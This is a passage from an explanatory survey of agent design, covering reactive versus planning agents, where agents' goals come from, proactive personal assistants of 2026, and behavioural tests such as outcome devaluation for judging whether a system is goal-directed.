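- Otherwise, book the train.

A circuit with two inputs can do this. It contains no prices, probabilities or value for arriving, but in these situations it makes the same bookings as the assistant that calculates. The two are behaviourally equivalent in Wooldridge's sense, as long as nothing else about the journey changes.

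Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, extended this idea to every situation an agent might meet. A universal plan gives a response for each possible state instead of a single sequence of actions. After every step, the agent looks at the present state and takes the action listed for it. If somebody sabotages its work, the agent responds to the resulting state. A planning program still compares actions, but it does so while building the universal plan, before the agent starts to act.

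### How large would the table be?

Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, objected that such a table would in general be impossibly large, even if filling it in took no work. If n yes-or-no features describe a situation, there are 2ⁿ possible situations, so each extra feature doubles the table. Ten features give 1,024 situations, thirty give about 1.07 billion, and forty give more than a trillion. An ordinary office contains far more than forty facts that might matter to a robot. Ginsberg concluded that an agent must observe its situation and think before it acts.

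Ginsberg's counting argument still applies to most tables even if the designer finds a shorter way to write them. With only two actions to choose from, thirty features allow 2 to the power of 1.07 billion different tables. A description of k bits can pick out at most 2ᵏ of them, so nearly all the tables need a description about a billion bits long, whatever notation the designer uses.

Schoppers argued in defence that real planning problems have structure, so the tables people want are not typical of all possible tables. For example, the assistant's first rule, "If the meeting is off, do nothing", covers half of a table with thirty features, about 537 million situations, because the other twenty-nine features make no difference when the meeting is off. The rules for the blue block compress the table even more. Ten different blocks can form about 59 million arrangements of stacks, and the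 same four rules work for every arrangement the agent can see, because they refer to "the top block of its stack" rather than to a particular block.

Ginsberg offered the fruitcake problem as one that universal plans could not feasibly handle. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman responded with a program, Blockhead, that solved it efficiently. Blockhead resembled Pengi, an earlier program by Philip Agre and Chapman that also did without classical planning.

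Ginsberg's counting argument is correct, and it rules out a method that would work for every possible table. A particular problem that looks hard may still have a compact reactive solution, as Chapman's example shows, but someone has to find the structure that makes the solution compact. Maes, who was sympathetic to reactive designs, acknowledged that finding that structure by hand becomes very difficult. In larger agents, the network that settles conflicts between modules often turns into "spaghetti" that is hard to debug.

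### When the goal or the world changes

A compiled agent and one that calculates its actions can behave identically over a fixed range of situations. They behave differently when something the designer treated as constant changes.

Suppose the traveller facing the rail strike can now join her meeting by video, which reduces the value of attending in person from 1,000 euros to 100. The flight's score falls to 0.7 × 100 − 240 = −170 and the train's to 0.3 × 100 − 90 = −60. Both scores are negative, so the assistant that calculates books neither. The circuit still books the flight, because there is a strike and the meeting is on. Psychologists use a similar change, called outcome devaluation, to test whether an animal's behaviour depends on its goal.

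A change in what an action achieves has the same effect. If the railway arranges buses that raise the train's chance of arriving in time to 0.8 during the strike, the train scores 710 at the original value and the flight scores 460. An assistant that learns this new probability switches back to the train and uses it in any other choice that involves the train. The circuit keeps booking flights until someone changes its rules.

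The assistant that calculates has this advantage only if it receives the new information. If nobody tells it about the buses, it books the flight too. A designer could give the circuit extra inputs for the value of the meeting and the availability of buses, and it would respond correctly to both. But the designer has to foresee each change, and every added feature can double the number of situations to cover.

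Learned links have a similar weakness. In Q-learning, which Maes describes, an agent learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. It can then act well by choosing the action with the highest expected reward. If its goals change, however, these values are wrong, and an agent using the basic method has to relearn them from scratch.

### A simulated animal with six problems

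Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, built a simulated world to test how well reactive agents manage when many needs compete. In it, a small animal must find food and water, escape predators, avoid hazards such as cliffs, keep itself clean, sleep in its den and find mates. Its score is the number of times it mates in its life. It usually misperceives anything not right next to it, and its actions can go wrong.

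When Tyrrell compared several mechanisms from robotics and the study of animal behaviour, Maes's network did poorly. According to Bryson's review, it tended to "dither", switching between related activities without completing a sequence. It was also biased against the final action that would satisfy a need, because a module at the end of a chain receives activation from fewer neighbours.

The best performer was Tyrrell's own extension of a design by Rosenblatt and Payton. All its parts work at once, and each raises or lowers the support for possible actions. Only at the end does the system choose the action with the most support. This allows compromises, so it can choose a direction that leads fairly near both food and water over one that leads only to food. Tyrrell considered the design nearly optimal because it takes every need into account at every moment.

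Bryson tested the opposite idea, that an animal might do better by ignoring much of its world. The system, Edmund, checks a short list of drives, such as fleeing and mating, in order of priority and follows only the rules under the first one that applies. The first version only pursued mates. It lived less than half a day on average but scored slightly above 2, beating Tyrrell's best version of Maes's network. Bryson then added behaviours one at a time, and picked six thresholds by trying 4,400 random settings and retesting the best.

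The table shows the average number of matings for Edmund and for Tyrrell's design, in Tyrrell's four worlds and in versions that Bryson made with much less food.

| World | Edmund, normal food | Tyrrell's design, normal food | Edmund, scarce food | Tyrrell's design, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Altered vision | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Poorer navigation | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
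| Altered movement and energy use | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

Edmund won in three of the four worlds at both levels of food, and all the differences were statistically significant. Its lead in the standard world grew from 13 per cent to 71 per cent when food was scarce. It was also much simpler, with 26 thresholds compared with 264 weights in Tyrrell's design. Bryson concluded that the effort of finding a good design matters more than using all the available information. The results support this for these two systems, but Bryson had adjusted Edmund over thousands of runs in the same simulation. Tyrrell's design also stayed ahead in the fourth world, even after Bryson changed Edmund to do better there.

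The experiment shows that an agent can balance six competing needs in a dangerous, changing world without constructing a plan. It doesn't show that reactive agents beat planners, because both systems are reactive. The simulation also supplied the animal with a remembered direction to its den and to food and water it had recently seen, so the animal's designers did not have to solve the memory problem that had troubled Herbert's designers.

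### Dividing the work between layers

Many robot builders came to combine planning and reacting, giving each the decisions it handles well. Bryson's review describes 3T, which has three layers, as the dominant design of this kind in the late 1990s. The bottom layer contains reactive behaviours, the middle layer selects prepared plan fragments to suit the situation, and the top layer is a planner that searches for a way to reach the goal.

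Suppose someone sends such a robot to fetch a tool from another room. The planner produces a rough plan to leave the room, follow the hall to the left, and go through the third door. For each step, the middle layer picks a routine, and if the door is shut, it switches to one for opening doors. The bottom layer steers around a person in the hall without waiting for a new plan. The planner doesn't have to model where people will walk, so it has far fewer possibilities to search.

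Engineers have used 3T to control mobile robots and mechanical arms that handle hazardous substances, and in simulation to run a whole space station, including its farming. There can still be more possibilities than the top-layer planner can search, but it has more time because the lower layers keep the robot safe while the planner runs. If the user wants the robot to fetch a book instead of the tool, the planner makes a new plan, and nobody has to rewrite the rules for avoiding people in the hall.

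## Where do an agent's goals come from?

A person chose the goal when the three-layer robot fetched a tool. The robot's planner picked the route and its lower layers handled doors and passers-by, but no part of it evaluated whether the tool was worth fetching. The travelling assistant likewise works towards a meeting that its owner decided to attend. Other agents form their own goals or reject goals that people offer them.

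### Autonomy from whom, and about what?

In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, Castelfranchi (1995) introduced the distinction between executive autonomy, where an agent chooses only the means, and motivational autonomy, where it chooses its goals as well. Castelfranchi also argued that autonomy is a relation, so an agent is always autonomous from someone or something. A later talk, *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (Castelfranchi, 2011), added that the relation holds for a particular goal and in a particular context. The travelling assistant may be free to choose between the train and the flight without asking its owner, yet have no say over whether she travels. If her employer pays for the trip, the assistant may have to ask about the train as well.

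An agent can also be autonomous from its surroundings. A drop in temperature determines what a thermostat does, but the assistant decides how to respond to a cancelled flight by comparing the news with its goal. For example, it does nothing if the meeting has already been called off.

To be autonomous from other agents, an agent needs some protection against their influence. Castelfranchi proposed two filters, one for beliefs and one for goals. Promises and threats can change an agent's goals, because it may agree to do something if it gains by doing so, but they cannot change its beliefs. A hotel could offer the assistant a discount for booking a room, but the discount isn't evidence that the hotel is near the station. Other agents can also influence an agent's goals indirectly, by changing the beliefs those goals depend on. For example, someone could change the assistant's goals without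 bargaining by convincing it that the meeting is off.

Castelfranchi lists four origins of goals. The table adds an example of each for the travelling assistant.

| Origin | How the goal arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Given | Evolution or a designer builds it in | Keep the owner's data private |
| Learned | The agent imitates others, or comes to value a means as an end | Avoid tight connections, after several missed ones |
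| Adopted | The agent takes it over from an order, a norm, a request or an exchange | Get the owner to her meeting |
| Discovered by reasoning | The agent finds that it needs a means to another goal | Get a ticket for the night train |

Planning produces the goals in the last row, so an agent needs only executive autonomy to acquire them. Language models acquire learned goals in training, which can also give them goals that nobody intended.

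An agent adopts someone's goal, in the sense used here, if it acquires the goal because it believes that person has it, and keeps it only as long as it believes this. If the traveller decides to stay at home, an assistant that adopted her goal will drop the trip once it finds out. An assistant whose designer gave it the goal "she is in the other city by ten" has no such reason to stop. Agents can also take goals from other agents, as when a planning program passes a hotel booking to a specialised booking program.

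An agent may adopt another agent's goal because it wants to help or because it expects something in return, like the butcher and the baker in Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations*, who provide dinner out of self-interest. It may also do so because the two share a goal that neither can reach alone.

### From motivations to goals

An agent can adopt a goal from another agent, but some agent must first generate that goal. *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) therefore distinguishes agents that generate goals from those that only serve them.

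Luck and d'Inverno define an agent unusually broadly, as any object that serves somebody's goal, even one that senses nothing. A cup on a table is only an object, but it is an agent while someone is using it to store coffee. They don't claim that the cup has a goal inside it, but they point out that people act as if objects can serve goals. A waiter will leave a half-full cup of tea if he thinks it is still serving a customer and clear it away if he thinks it isn't.

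On one account, an autonomous agent has motivations as well as goals. A motivation is a desire or preference that can lead the agent to generate goals. Unlike a goal, it doesn't specify a state of affairs to bring about. Greed, for instance, is a motivation that may give rise to the goal of robbing a bank.

Their main example is a robot that fits tyres on a production line. It has three motivations: achievement (fitting tyres), hunger (keeping its power up) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). It normally generates goals of fitting tyres. When its power runs low, it may generate the goal of recharging instead, and when it has worked so long that it might overheat, it can generate the goal of pausing.

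Luck and d'Inverno describe this choice formally. The agent has a store of known goals, called its goalbase. Let M be its motivations and G its current goals, and let effect(M, G, X) be a number for how well achieving a further set of goals X would satisfy those motivations. The agent looks for a set X in its goalbase such that

effect(M, G, X) ≥ effect(M, G, Y) for every other set Y in the goalbase

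and then adds X to its current goals.

Suppose the tyre robot considers one new goal at a time. Fitting the next tyre always scores 10, while recharging scores 1 for every 5 per cent of charge missing from the battery. At 80 per cent charge, recharging scores 4, so the robot fits the tyre. At 20 per cent, recharging scores 16, so the robot goes to the charger. The robot's choice changes with its internal state, even though the car in front of it is the same.

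The agent also uses this calculation to decide whether to adopt a goal that someone else proposes. Anyone can use a cup that nobody else is using, but an autonomous agent adopts a goal only if no other set of goals in its goalbase would serve its motivations better. If the foreman asks the tyre robot to sweep the floor when its battery is at 20 per cent, he has to make sweeping worth more than 16 to it. Luck and d'Inverno therefore treat getting an autonomous agent to adopt a goal as negotiation or persuasion.

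### Did the designer choose the goals after all?

The robot did not choose to care about tyres or batteries. An engineer supplied its three motivations, their strengths and the goalbase, so one could object that the goals it "generates" are indirectly the engineer's.

*Autonomy*, by Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, defines autonomous agents as those whose goals come from their own motivations, so that the chain of adopted goals ends with them. It treats motivations as innate and accepts that they may stay fixed throughout an agent's life. Evolution gave dogs hunger, but it did not decide that a particular dog would raid a particular bin. Similarly, an engineer who sets the strength of a robot's motivations need not foresee every goal they will produce.

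This reply shows that an outside source does not by itself rule out goal generation, since animals' motivations have one too, but it doesn't show that the robot is independent of its engineer. If the three motivations are described as terms in a single utility function, and the new goals as means of increasing it, the robot has only executive autonomy, under an objective vague enough to leave a lot open. For a machine this simple, that description seems just as good as saying that it generates its own goals. Its switch to recharging could even be compiled into the rule "if charge is below 50 per cent, recharge", as Kaelbling and Rosenschein's compiler turned goals into rules.

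Castelfranchi's relational view removes much of the disagreement because we don't have to decide whether the tyre robot is autonomous in general. The robot is autonomous from the foreman about when to recharge, but not from its engineer about whether power matters.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) classifies agents by whether anyone has authority over them, regardless of where their goals came from. An agent is "delegated" if somebody holds a mandate over it, meaning an authorisation they can revoke that specifies what the agent may do on their behalf. Otherwise the agent is autonomous, even if all its goals came from outside. This is a definition rather than a finding, but it is useful in practice because a user can usually find out who has authority over an assistant more easily than where its preferences came from.

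### Forming a goal when something goes wrong

An agent also needs to notice when it should pursue a different goal. The planners described earlier could change their plans, but only a person could change their goal. Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila argue in *Goal Reasoning* (2013) that in a complex environment, designers can't specify in advance which goal the agent should pursue in every possible state. Ginsberg had objected to tables of actions for a similar reason.

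In *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010) proposed goal-driven autonomy, a framework for agents that reason about their own goals. They built an agent, ARTUE, that combined a planner with components for explaining events and managing goals. In tests on a Navy training simulation, each component contributed to ARTUE's performance.

A simpler agent makes the steps easier to follow. Kondrakunta and Cox, in *Autonomous Goal Selection Operation for Agent Based Architectures*, describe MIDCA, a program that builds towers from blocks. It is trying to put block A on block B when a block catches fire. The program then works through the cycle as follows:

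1. It expects something. Its model of the world describes what it should find as it carries out its plan, and a burning block is not part of that.
2. It detects a discrepancy. What it perceives does not match the model.
3. It explains the discrepancy by forming a hypothesis about what is happening.
4. It forms a new goal that would remove the discrepancy, in this case putting out the fire. It also sets up a monitor that will alert it if the reason for the goal disappears.
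5. It ranks its goals. It places the new goal above all the others and suspends the stacking. When the fire is out, it goes back to putting A on B.

The explanation matters because different causes call for different goals. If a stray spark started the fire, the agent only needs to put it out. If someone is setting fires, the agent also has a reason to find that person to prevent more.

Ranking goals gets harder when the agent can't achieve them all. Kondrakunta and Cox gave their program sets of towers to build before a deadline, with one point for each block in a finished tower and nothing for an unfinished one. In one case, the deadline is 10 units of time and the towers are 4, 2, 5 and 3 blocks high, which the program estimates will take 5.4, 2.2, 8.4 and 3.4 units to build. If the program takes the goals in the order they arrived, it finishes the first two towers and scores 6 out of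 14. If it compares all the combinations that fit within the deadline, it builds the towers of 4 and 3 blocks and scores 7.

The two researchers also use the ratio of points to time to decide which tower to build first. That ratio would be a poor way to choose which goals to keep here. The two shortest towers have the highest ratios, but building them would leave the program no time for a third, so it would score only 5. An agent that ranks its goals one by one can therefore do worse than one that ignores their value and takes them in the order they arrive.

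In a collection edited by Aha and colleagues, Robert Bobrow and colleagues describe a simulated driver that benefits from switching goals. The car begins a turn on an unexpected patch of ice. In the first version, the driver keeps its goal of following the route, so it responds to the missed turn by turning the wheel further, and the car crashes into a building. In the second version, the driver detects that steering no longer has the predicted effect. It suspends the goal of following the route and switches to regaining control and avoiding a crash, so it steers in the direction the car is moving and applies the brakes. The car misses its turn but stops safely beyond the ice. The driver works out a new route, records ice as a hazard, and drives around the next patch.

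Bobrow and colleagues gave the driver its safety goals in advance. ARTUE's designers wrote rules that set which goal to form in each situation and how important that goal was. These agents decide when a goal applies and which one comes first, but people set the range of goals they can form. In 2013, Aha and colleagues knew of no mature application of goal reasoning.

### The assistants of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, three large AI companies released personal assistants that can act without waiting for a request. Meta's Muse appeared on 8 September, OpenAI's Dots appeared on 29 September, and Anthropic announced Claude Duet on 21 October. All three use large language models, so nobody has to write a rule for each goal the assistants might form.

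Muse usually starts from a goal that its user states, such as following a year-long exercise plan or setting up a business. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that, according to Meta, Muse helps the person draw up a plan and then carries it out by itself, for example by completing web forms or bargaining for them. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) says that Muse works out its own plan for a request and goes ahead once the user authorises it. Planning and acting on a user's goal is executive autonomy, but Muse also suggests ideas, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet* (Shao, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent within about six weeks, and that about a quarter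 used it on any given day.

OpenAI gives its Dots more freedom to find tasks. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. It can monitor ongoing work and either suggest the next step or complete it. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on 2 December, describes an assistant that takes on "ongoing responsibilities" and looks for ways to help before its user asks. In one example, the assistant notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks whether the shop matches prices and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

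The user in this example never set the goal of getting a refund. The assistant derived it from a more general wish, such as saving money, much as Luck and d'Inverno's agents derive goals from their own motivations. But here the wish is the user's, and the assistant has to infer it.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) presents the app as a "proactive agent". It sends a briefing every morning, drafts next steps, and then, according to Anthropic's *Claude Duet*, "goes quiet until something needs you". In the company's example, the owner of a café business is about to open a branch in Chicago, and Duet has built a 41-item checklist from her last two openings. It reports that 33 items are done or on track, that it is watching seven, and that one needs her attention today, a health permit with a $640 fee. Duet has already filled in the form. After she approves the fee, it pays it and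 asks the county for an inspection on one of two dates.

| Assistant | What the user sets | What the assistant decides |
|---|---|---|
| Muse | A goal, and permission to go ahead | The plan and its steps, and which ideas to suggest |
| Dots | Ongoing responsibilities, connected apps, and approval of sensitive actions | Which changes matter, and which next step to suggest or complete |
| Duet | Connected accounts, saved preferences, and approval of steps such as payments | What to put in the briefing, what to draft, and when to send a message |

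The companies' pages describe what these assistants were designed to do and give only successful examples. The companies don't report there how often an assistant picks the wrong thing to work on or misses something its user would have wanted to know.

### When is it worth acting unasked?

Shao reports that the Duet assistant checks its user's accounts every few hours rather than continuously, because its checks count towards the user's usage limit. A timer therefore starts much of its unprompted activity. By the test in *Proactive Service Agents*, a timer going off is not a proactive decision, but the assistant makes one when it has looked at the inbox and decides whether anything in it deserves a message.

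The full definition in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey from September 2026, has four conditions. The system must introduce something its instructions did not imply, such as a new subgoal or a time to act. It must have had a real alternative, such as staying silent. It must choose based on its beliefs about the user's aims, the situation and the consequences. Finally, its objective must include a benefit that the user would endorse or that serves a shared task. An alarm the system is obliged to raise fails the second condition, and an unprompted message that serves only an advertiser fails the fourth.

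An's survey of such assistants, *When Should the Agent Speak?*, is built around one rule: intervene if and only if the expected benefit of acting exceeds the expected cost of interrupting. If the assistant thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a refund on the television that is now 300 dollars cheaper, the expected benefit of telling the owner is 0.5 × 300 = 150 dollars. Interrupting her during a presentation might cost her the equivalent of 200 dollars, so the assistant should stay silent, but if she is answering emails, the cost might be 20 dollars and the assistant should tell her.

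But the assistant could wait until the evening, when the penalty for interrupting would be only 5. *Proactive Service Agents* includes this option in the value of staying silent, so it compares the best intervention available now with the best outcome that could follow from staying silent for now.

| Situation | Value of telling her now | Value of waiting until evening |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a presentation, offer lasts all week | 150 − 200 = −50 | 150 − 5 = 145 |
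| Answering emails, offer lasts all week | 150 − 20 = 130 | 150 − 5 = 145 |
| Answering emails, offer ends within the hour | 150 − 20 = 130 | 0 |

In the second row, speaking has a net benefit, but the assistant should still wait. In the third, waiting would lose the refund, so the assistant should speak, as it should whenever the chance of a refund is above 20/300, or about 7 per cent. It may claim the refund without asking only if it already has permission, because in the survey's model no expected benefit, however large, makes up for missing permission.

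The calculation is easy given the numbers, but assistants have no reliable source for them. An finds that researchers carefully worked out how much interruptions disrupt people between 1999 and 2017, when no assistant could make much use of the results. Researchers working on today's far more capable assistants have rediscovered only parts of that work. Developers of health apps can randomly vary when the app prompts people and measure whether their health behaviour changes, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent measure of success for a general assistant.

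Feedback from users fills only part of the gap. Users can reject a bad suggestion, but *Proactive Service Agents* points out that when an assistant stays silent, it can't observe whether the user needed help. An assistant that learns only from accepted and rejected suggestions may therefore favour moments when people readily say yes, and overlook people it could have helped.

The value of a message also depends on what else is happening. Ferreira imagines an assistant that receives a critical warning from its user's workplace, a burst of family messages about a school event, and an alert that the user hasn't moved for hours. The warning should come first, the alert can wait for a pause, and the assistant can summarise the messages later. But if the messages are about one of the children being taken to hospital, they should come first, and a colleague can handle the warning. To serve its user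 well, the assistant must raise the signals in the right order as well as detect them correctly.

### Which goals do language models choose?

An assistant that picks goals for a person relies on its language model to judge what is worth pursuing. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models choose goals the way people do, using a game about brewing potions. On each turn, the player chooses one of six potions, picks two or four ingredients in order, and learns whether the recipe was right. The potions share hidden structure, so knowing some recipes helps the player find others.

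After a short practice with assigned potions, players had 144 turns on which they could choose any potion. They then took a surprise test in which they had to make every potion, including two new ones whose recipes they could work out from the others. Nobody had offered them a reward for learning the recipes. The researchers compared earlier results from 175 people with 50 runs of each of five models. Four were general-purpose models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5), and the fifth, Centaur, was trained on psychology experiments to imitate people. The models played a text version of the game and could see their own earlier choices.

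| Measure | People's average | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recipes during free choice | 40% | Higher for Gemini, GPT-5 and Qwen; lower for Claude and Centaur |
| Correct recipes in the surprise test, familiar potions | 64% | Lower for most; nearly perfect for Gemini |
| Turns spent on the easier, two-ingredient potions | 61% | Higher for GPT-5, Claude and Qwen; similar for Gemini and Centaur |
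| Turns on which the player repeated the previous potion | 54% | Higher for most; similar for Gemini; lower for Centaur |

People tended to learn one recipe after another and then cycle back through them. GPT-5 and Qwen were better than people at brewing the potions they chose, but did much worse in the test because they had kept making potions they already knew. Claude did poorly throughout. Gemini came closest to people, but it too spread its choices less evenly across the potions than they did. Runs of the same model resembled each other far more than people resembled one another. Across all the measures combined, every model differed more from the person most like it than people did from the person most like them.

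Molinaro and colleagues tried several ways to close the gap between the models and people. Asking the models to reason step by step improved their brewing, but most of the differences in their goals remained. Telling them to act like the human participants had little effect. Replacing potions with acrobatic moves, while keeping the structure of the task the same, greatly improved Claude's performance, so at least some of its difficulty came from the wording. The conclusions also held when a later model, GPT-5.4, played the same on-screen version of the task that people had played.

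These results are good evidence that the models tested cannot stand in for people in this kind of experiment. They are weaker evidence about Dots, Muse or Duet, which use newer models and know a lot about their users. The researchers also ran GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting. They acknowledge that newer models may behave differently and that their findings still need to be confirmed in everyday settings. They worry that people will let an AI choose for them without knowing how different the choice will be, though they don't think an AI should always choose as people do.

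The game also gave models six goals to choose from, so it tested how they select goals rather than how they come up with them. And it can't show why a model kept brewing the same potion. The model may have preferred an easy success to learning something new. Or it may have thought that successful brewing was the task it had been set, and so pursued what it believed was the experimenter's goal.

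## How can an observer tell whether a system is goal-directed?

The potion game showed which potions each model chose, but not which goal its choices served. An observer faces the same problem with any system whose inner workings nobody can read. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour is organised around a goal. Researchers have proposed several ways to detect or measure it from behaviour.

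### Any behaviour fits some goal

An observer could look for a goal that the behaviour serves well. The trouble is that there always is one. Take any policy that fixes an action a for each history h, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An observer can define a utility function that gives the highest possible utility to whatever a system does at each step. By this standard, an assistant that follows the rule "if cancelled, book the next flight" perfectly pursues the goal of booking the next flight after each cancellation, and a stone perfectly pursues the goal of lying still.

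This result matters in a debate about whether advanced AI will tend to be goal-directed. Some people have concluded that it will, because mathematicians have proved that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued against this link between consistency and goal-directedness, and Grace (2021) defends it in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. The construction above partly supports Shah, because if every policy maximises some utility function, then knowing that a system maximises one does not help predict what it will do. Grace's claim that there is a "force" towards goal-directed behaviour therefore needs further assumptions, such as that the system's utility depends on outcomes in the world rather than on its own actions.

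MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that any measure of goal-directedness has to exclude utility functions that merely "overfit" the behaviour they are supposed to explain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" offers one way to do so. An observer who takes this stance treats a system as if it had beliefs and goals, which Dennett considered justified when it helps to predict what the system will do.

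The utility function above fails Dennett's test because nobody can write it down without already knowing what the system will do in every situation. The goal of getting a traveller to her meeting passes because an observer who knows this goal and the travel options can predict that the assistant will book the train tonight, the flight if there is a strike, and nothing if the meeting is off. A thermostat is a weaker case because an observer can predict its behaviour just as well from its two rules as by supposing that it wants the room warm.

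An observer who assumes that a system has a goal can also predict it well for a while and then fail. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot whose program finds anything that looks blue and shoots it with a laser. An observer might suppose that the robot is trying to rid the world of blue things. But if someone fits its camera with a lens that makes yellow things look blue, it will shoot yellow things. A robot that really had the goal might make the same mistake at first, but it would correct for the lens once it learned about it. This robot cannot use that information. The observer could not discover this by watching the robot on an ordinary day, and so has to change something about its situation.

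### Making a reward worthless

Psychologists developed such a test for animals. When a hungry rat presses a lever that delivers food, it may do so because it expects food and wants it, or because past rewards have built a direct link between seeing the lever and pressing it. Both explanations predict the same behaviour as long as the rat wants the food.

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson separated the two explanations by changing the value of the food, an example of outcome devaluation. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then paired eating the pellets with illness. A rat that presses to get pellets should now press less, while a rat that presses out of habit should keep pressing.

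*A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* reports a version with two levers, which works as follows:

1. The rats learn that each lever earns a different food.
2. They eat one of the foods until they have had enough of it, which lowers its value to them but leaves the other food attractive.
3. For five minutes they have access to both levers, but neither delivers any food.

The experimenters compared three groups of rats that had received different drug treatments. In a five-minute test, all three groups pressed the lever for the devalued food less than the other lever, and the experimenters found no evidence that the drugs affected this choice. No food arrived during the test, so the rats could not have learned from it which lever was now worth pressing. They had to combine what they remembered about each lever with how much they currently wanted its food.

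*Stimulus control of habits* (2023) shows why the test should withhold food. Rats earned sugar pellets by learning which of two levers to press for each of two signals. The experimenters then used lithium chloride to give some rats an aversion to the pellets, and those rats ate far fewer of them. But in a test without food, they pressed the correct lever about as much as rats without the aversion. They pressed less only in a test where the pellets came back. If the experimenters had run only that last test, the rats would have looked goal-directed, although their pressing without food was a habit.

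Experimenters can also change what an action achieves. Bornstein and Daw (2011) describe this in *Multiplicity of control in the basal ganglia* as the other usual way to tell goal-directed actions from habits. For example, the experimenter can start delivering pellets just as often when the rat does nothing. The pellets are as good as before, but pressing no longer brings extra ones, so a rat that presses to get pellets has no reason to continue.

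Whether an animal passes the test can depend on its training. Rats with moderate training tend to stop pressing for a devalued food, while rats with much more training tend to persist. Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), explain such results with two brain systems. One is associated with the prefrontal cortex and works out the consequences of actions. The other is associated with a deeper region called the dorsolateral striatum and relies on stored values, much as Q-learning does. Using stored values takes little computation, but they adapt slowly. Working out consequences takes more computation but makes better use of experience. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain uses whichever system should be more accurate at the time.

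Engineers can build this mixture into software, which makes its effect on the test easy to see. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, describe simulated people who choose each action by its score

w × (value for the goal) + (1 − w) × (strength of the habit)

where stress and tiredness lower the weight w. Suppose a habitual action has a strength of 0.8 but is now worth only 0.1 to the goal, while a new action is worth 0.9 and has no habit behind it. At w = 0.6, the habitual action scores 0.38 and the new one 0.54, so the simulated person does the new thing. If stress lowers w to 0.3, the scores become 0.59 and 0.27, and the habit wins. An observer who ran the devaluation test only once would get the wrong idea about this system either way.

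### Who still books after the meeting is cancelled?

The same test applies to the travelling assistants. Suppose the organisers cancel the meeting at eight in the evening, in a message every assistant can read, and the airline cancels the traveller's flight at nine.

| Assistant | Does it book a journey? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule "if cancelled, book the next flight" | Yes | Its rule doesn't mention the meeting |
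| Calculates expected utility | No | Both journeys now cost money and achieve nothing |
| Runs the compiled circuit | No | Its designer wrote a rule for a cancelled meeting |
| Is single-mindedly committed to getting her there | Yes | The journey is still possible |
| Is open-mindedly committed to getting her there | No | It no longer has the goal |
| Waits for requests | No | Nobody has asked it to book anything |

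The test correctly separates the rule-following assistant from the one that calculates, but it gives the wrong result for others. The circuit passes although it compares nothing, because its designer foresaw this change. The single-minded assistant fails although it plans its journeys towards a goal. Its goal is to get the traveller to the other city, and the cancellation affected only the reason for that goal. The assistant that waits for requests would have done nothing in any case.

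An observer can catch some of these errors by changing the situation further. For example, when the traveller could attend by video during the rail strike, the circuit still booked a flight, but the assistant that calculates did not. The observer can also ask the waiting assistant to sort out tomorrow's travel and see whether its answer accounts for the cancellation. The best evidence comes from changes that no designer is likely to have foreseen, as long as the observer checks that the assistant received the news.

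### The same test for AI agents

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (November 2026), Schulz and Scheuber proposed running a devaluation experiment on AI agents. They want to know whether such agents could help explain compulsive behaviour in people, but their design would also be useful for judging whether an agent is goal-directed.

In their design, an agent earns rewards by responding to cues. The experimenters train one copy of the agent briefly and an identical copy for much longer, which they couldn't do with a rat. They then make one outcome worthless, either by telling the agent or by cutting that outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase without telling it. The agent gets no feedback in the final test, for the same reason that the rats got no food.

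Schulz and Scheuber warn that devaluation tasks are so simple that an agent can solve them in many ways, so its behaviour alone is weak evidence of how it chose. An agent that keeps responding for an outcome that has lost its value may have too strong a link from cue to response, or a poor record of which response earns which outcome. To find out which, the experimenters would also test what the agent knows and switch off the pathway from cue to response inside the network. The agent should then start to respond to the outcome's value again if the habit was overriding sound knowledge, but not if its knowledge was poor. Switching off the pathway works only if the experimenters can tell it apart from the part of the network that holds the agent's knowledge, which they often can't.

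Language models raise a further problem because they were trained on text about these experiments. A model might stop responding for a devalued outcome, or persist after long training, because textbooks usually describe that result. Schulz and Scheuber suggest asking models from other developers to predict the result beforehand. If they predict it correctly from the description alone, the result doesn't show whether the tested model formed a habit or continued familiar text. They also suggest giving an untrained copy a written description of the training history and checking whether it behaves the same way. Nobody had run the experiment when they published the design.

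### Would it act differently if the world worked differently?

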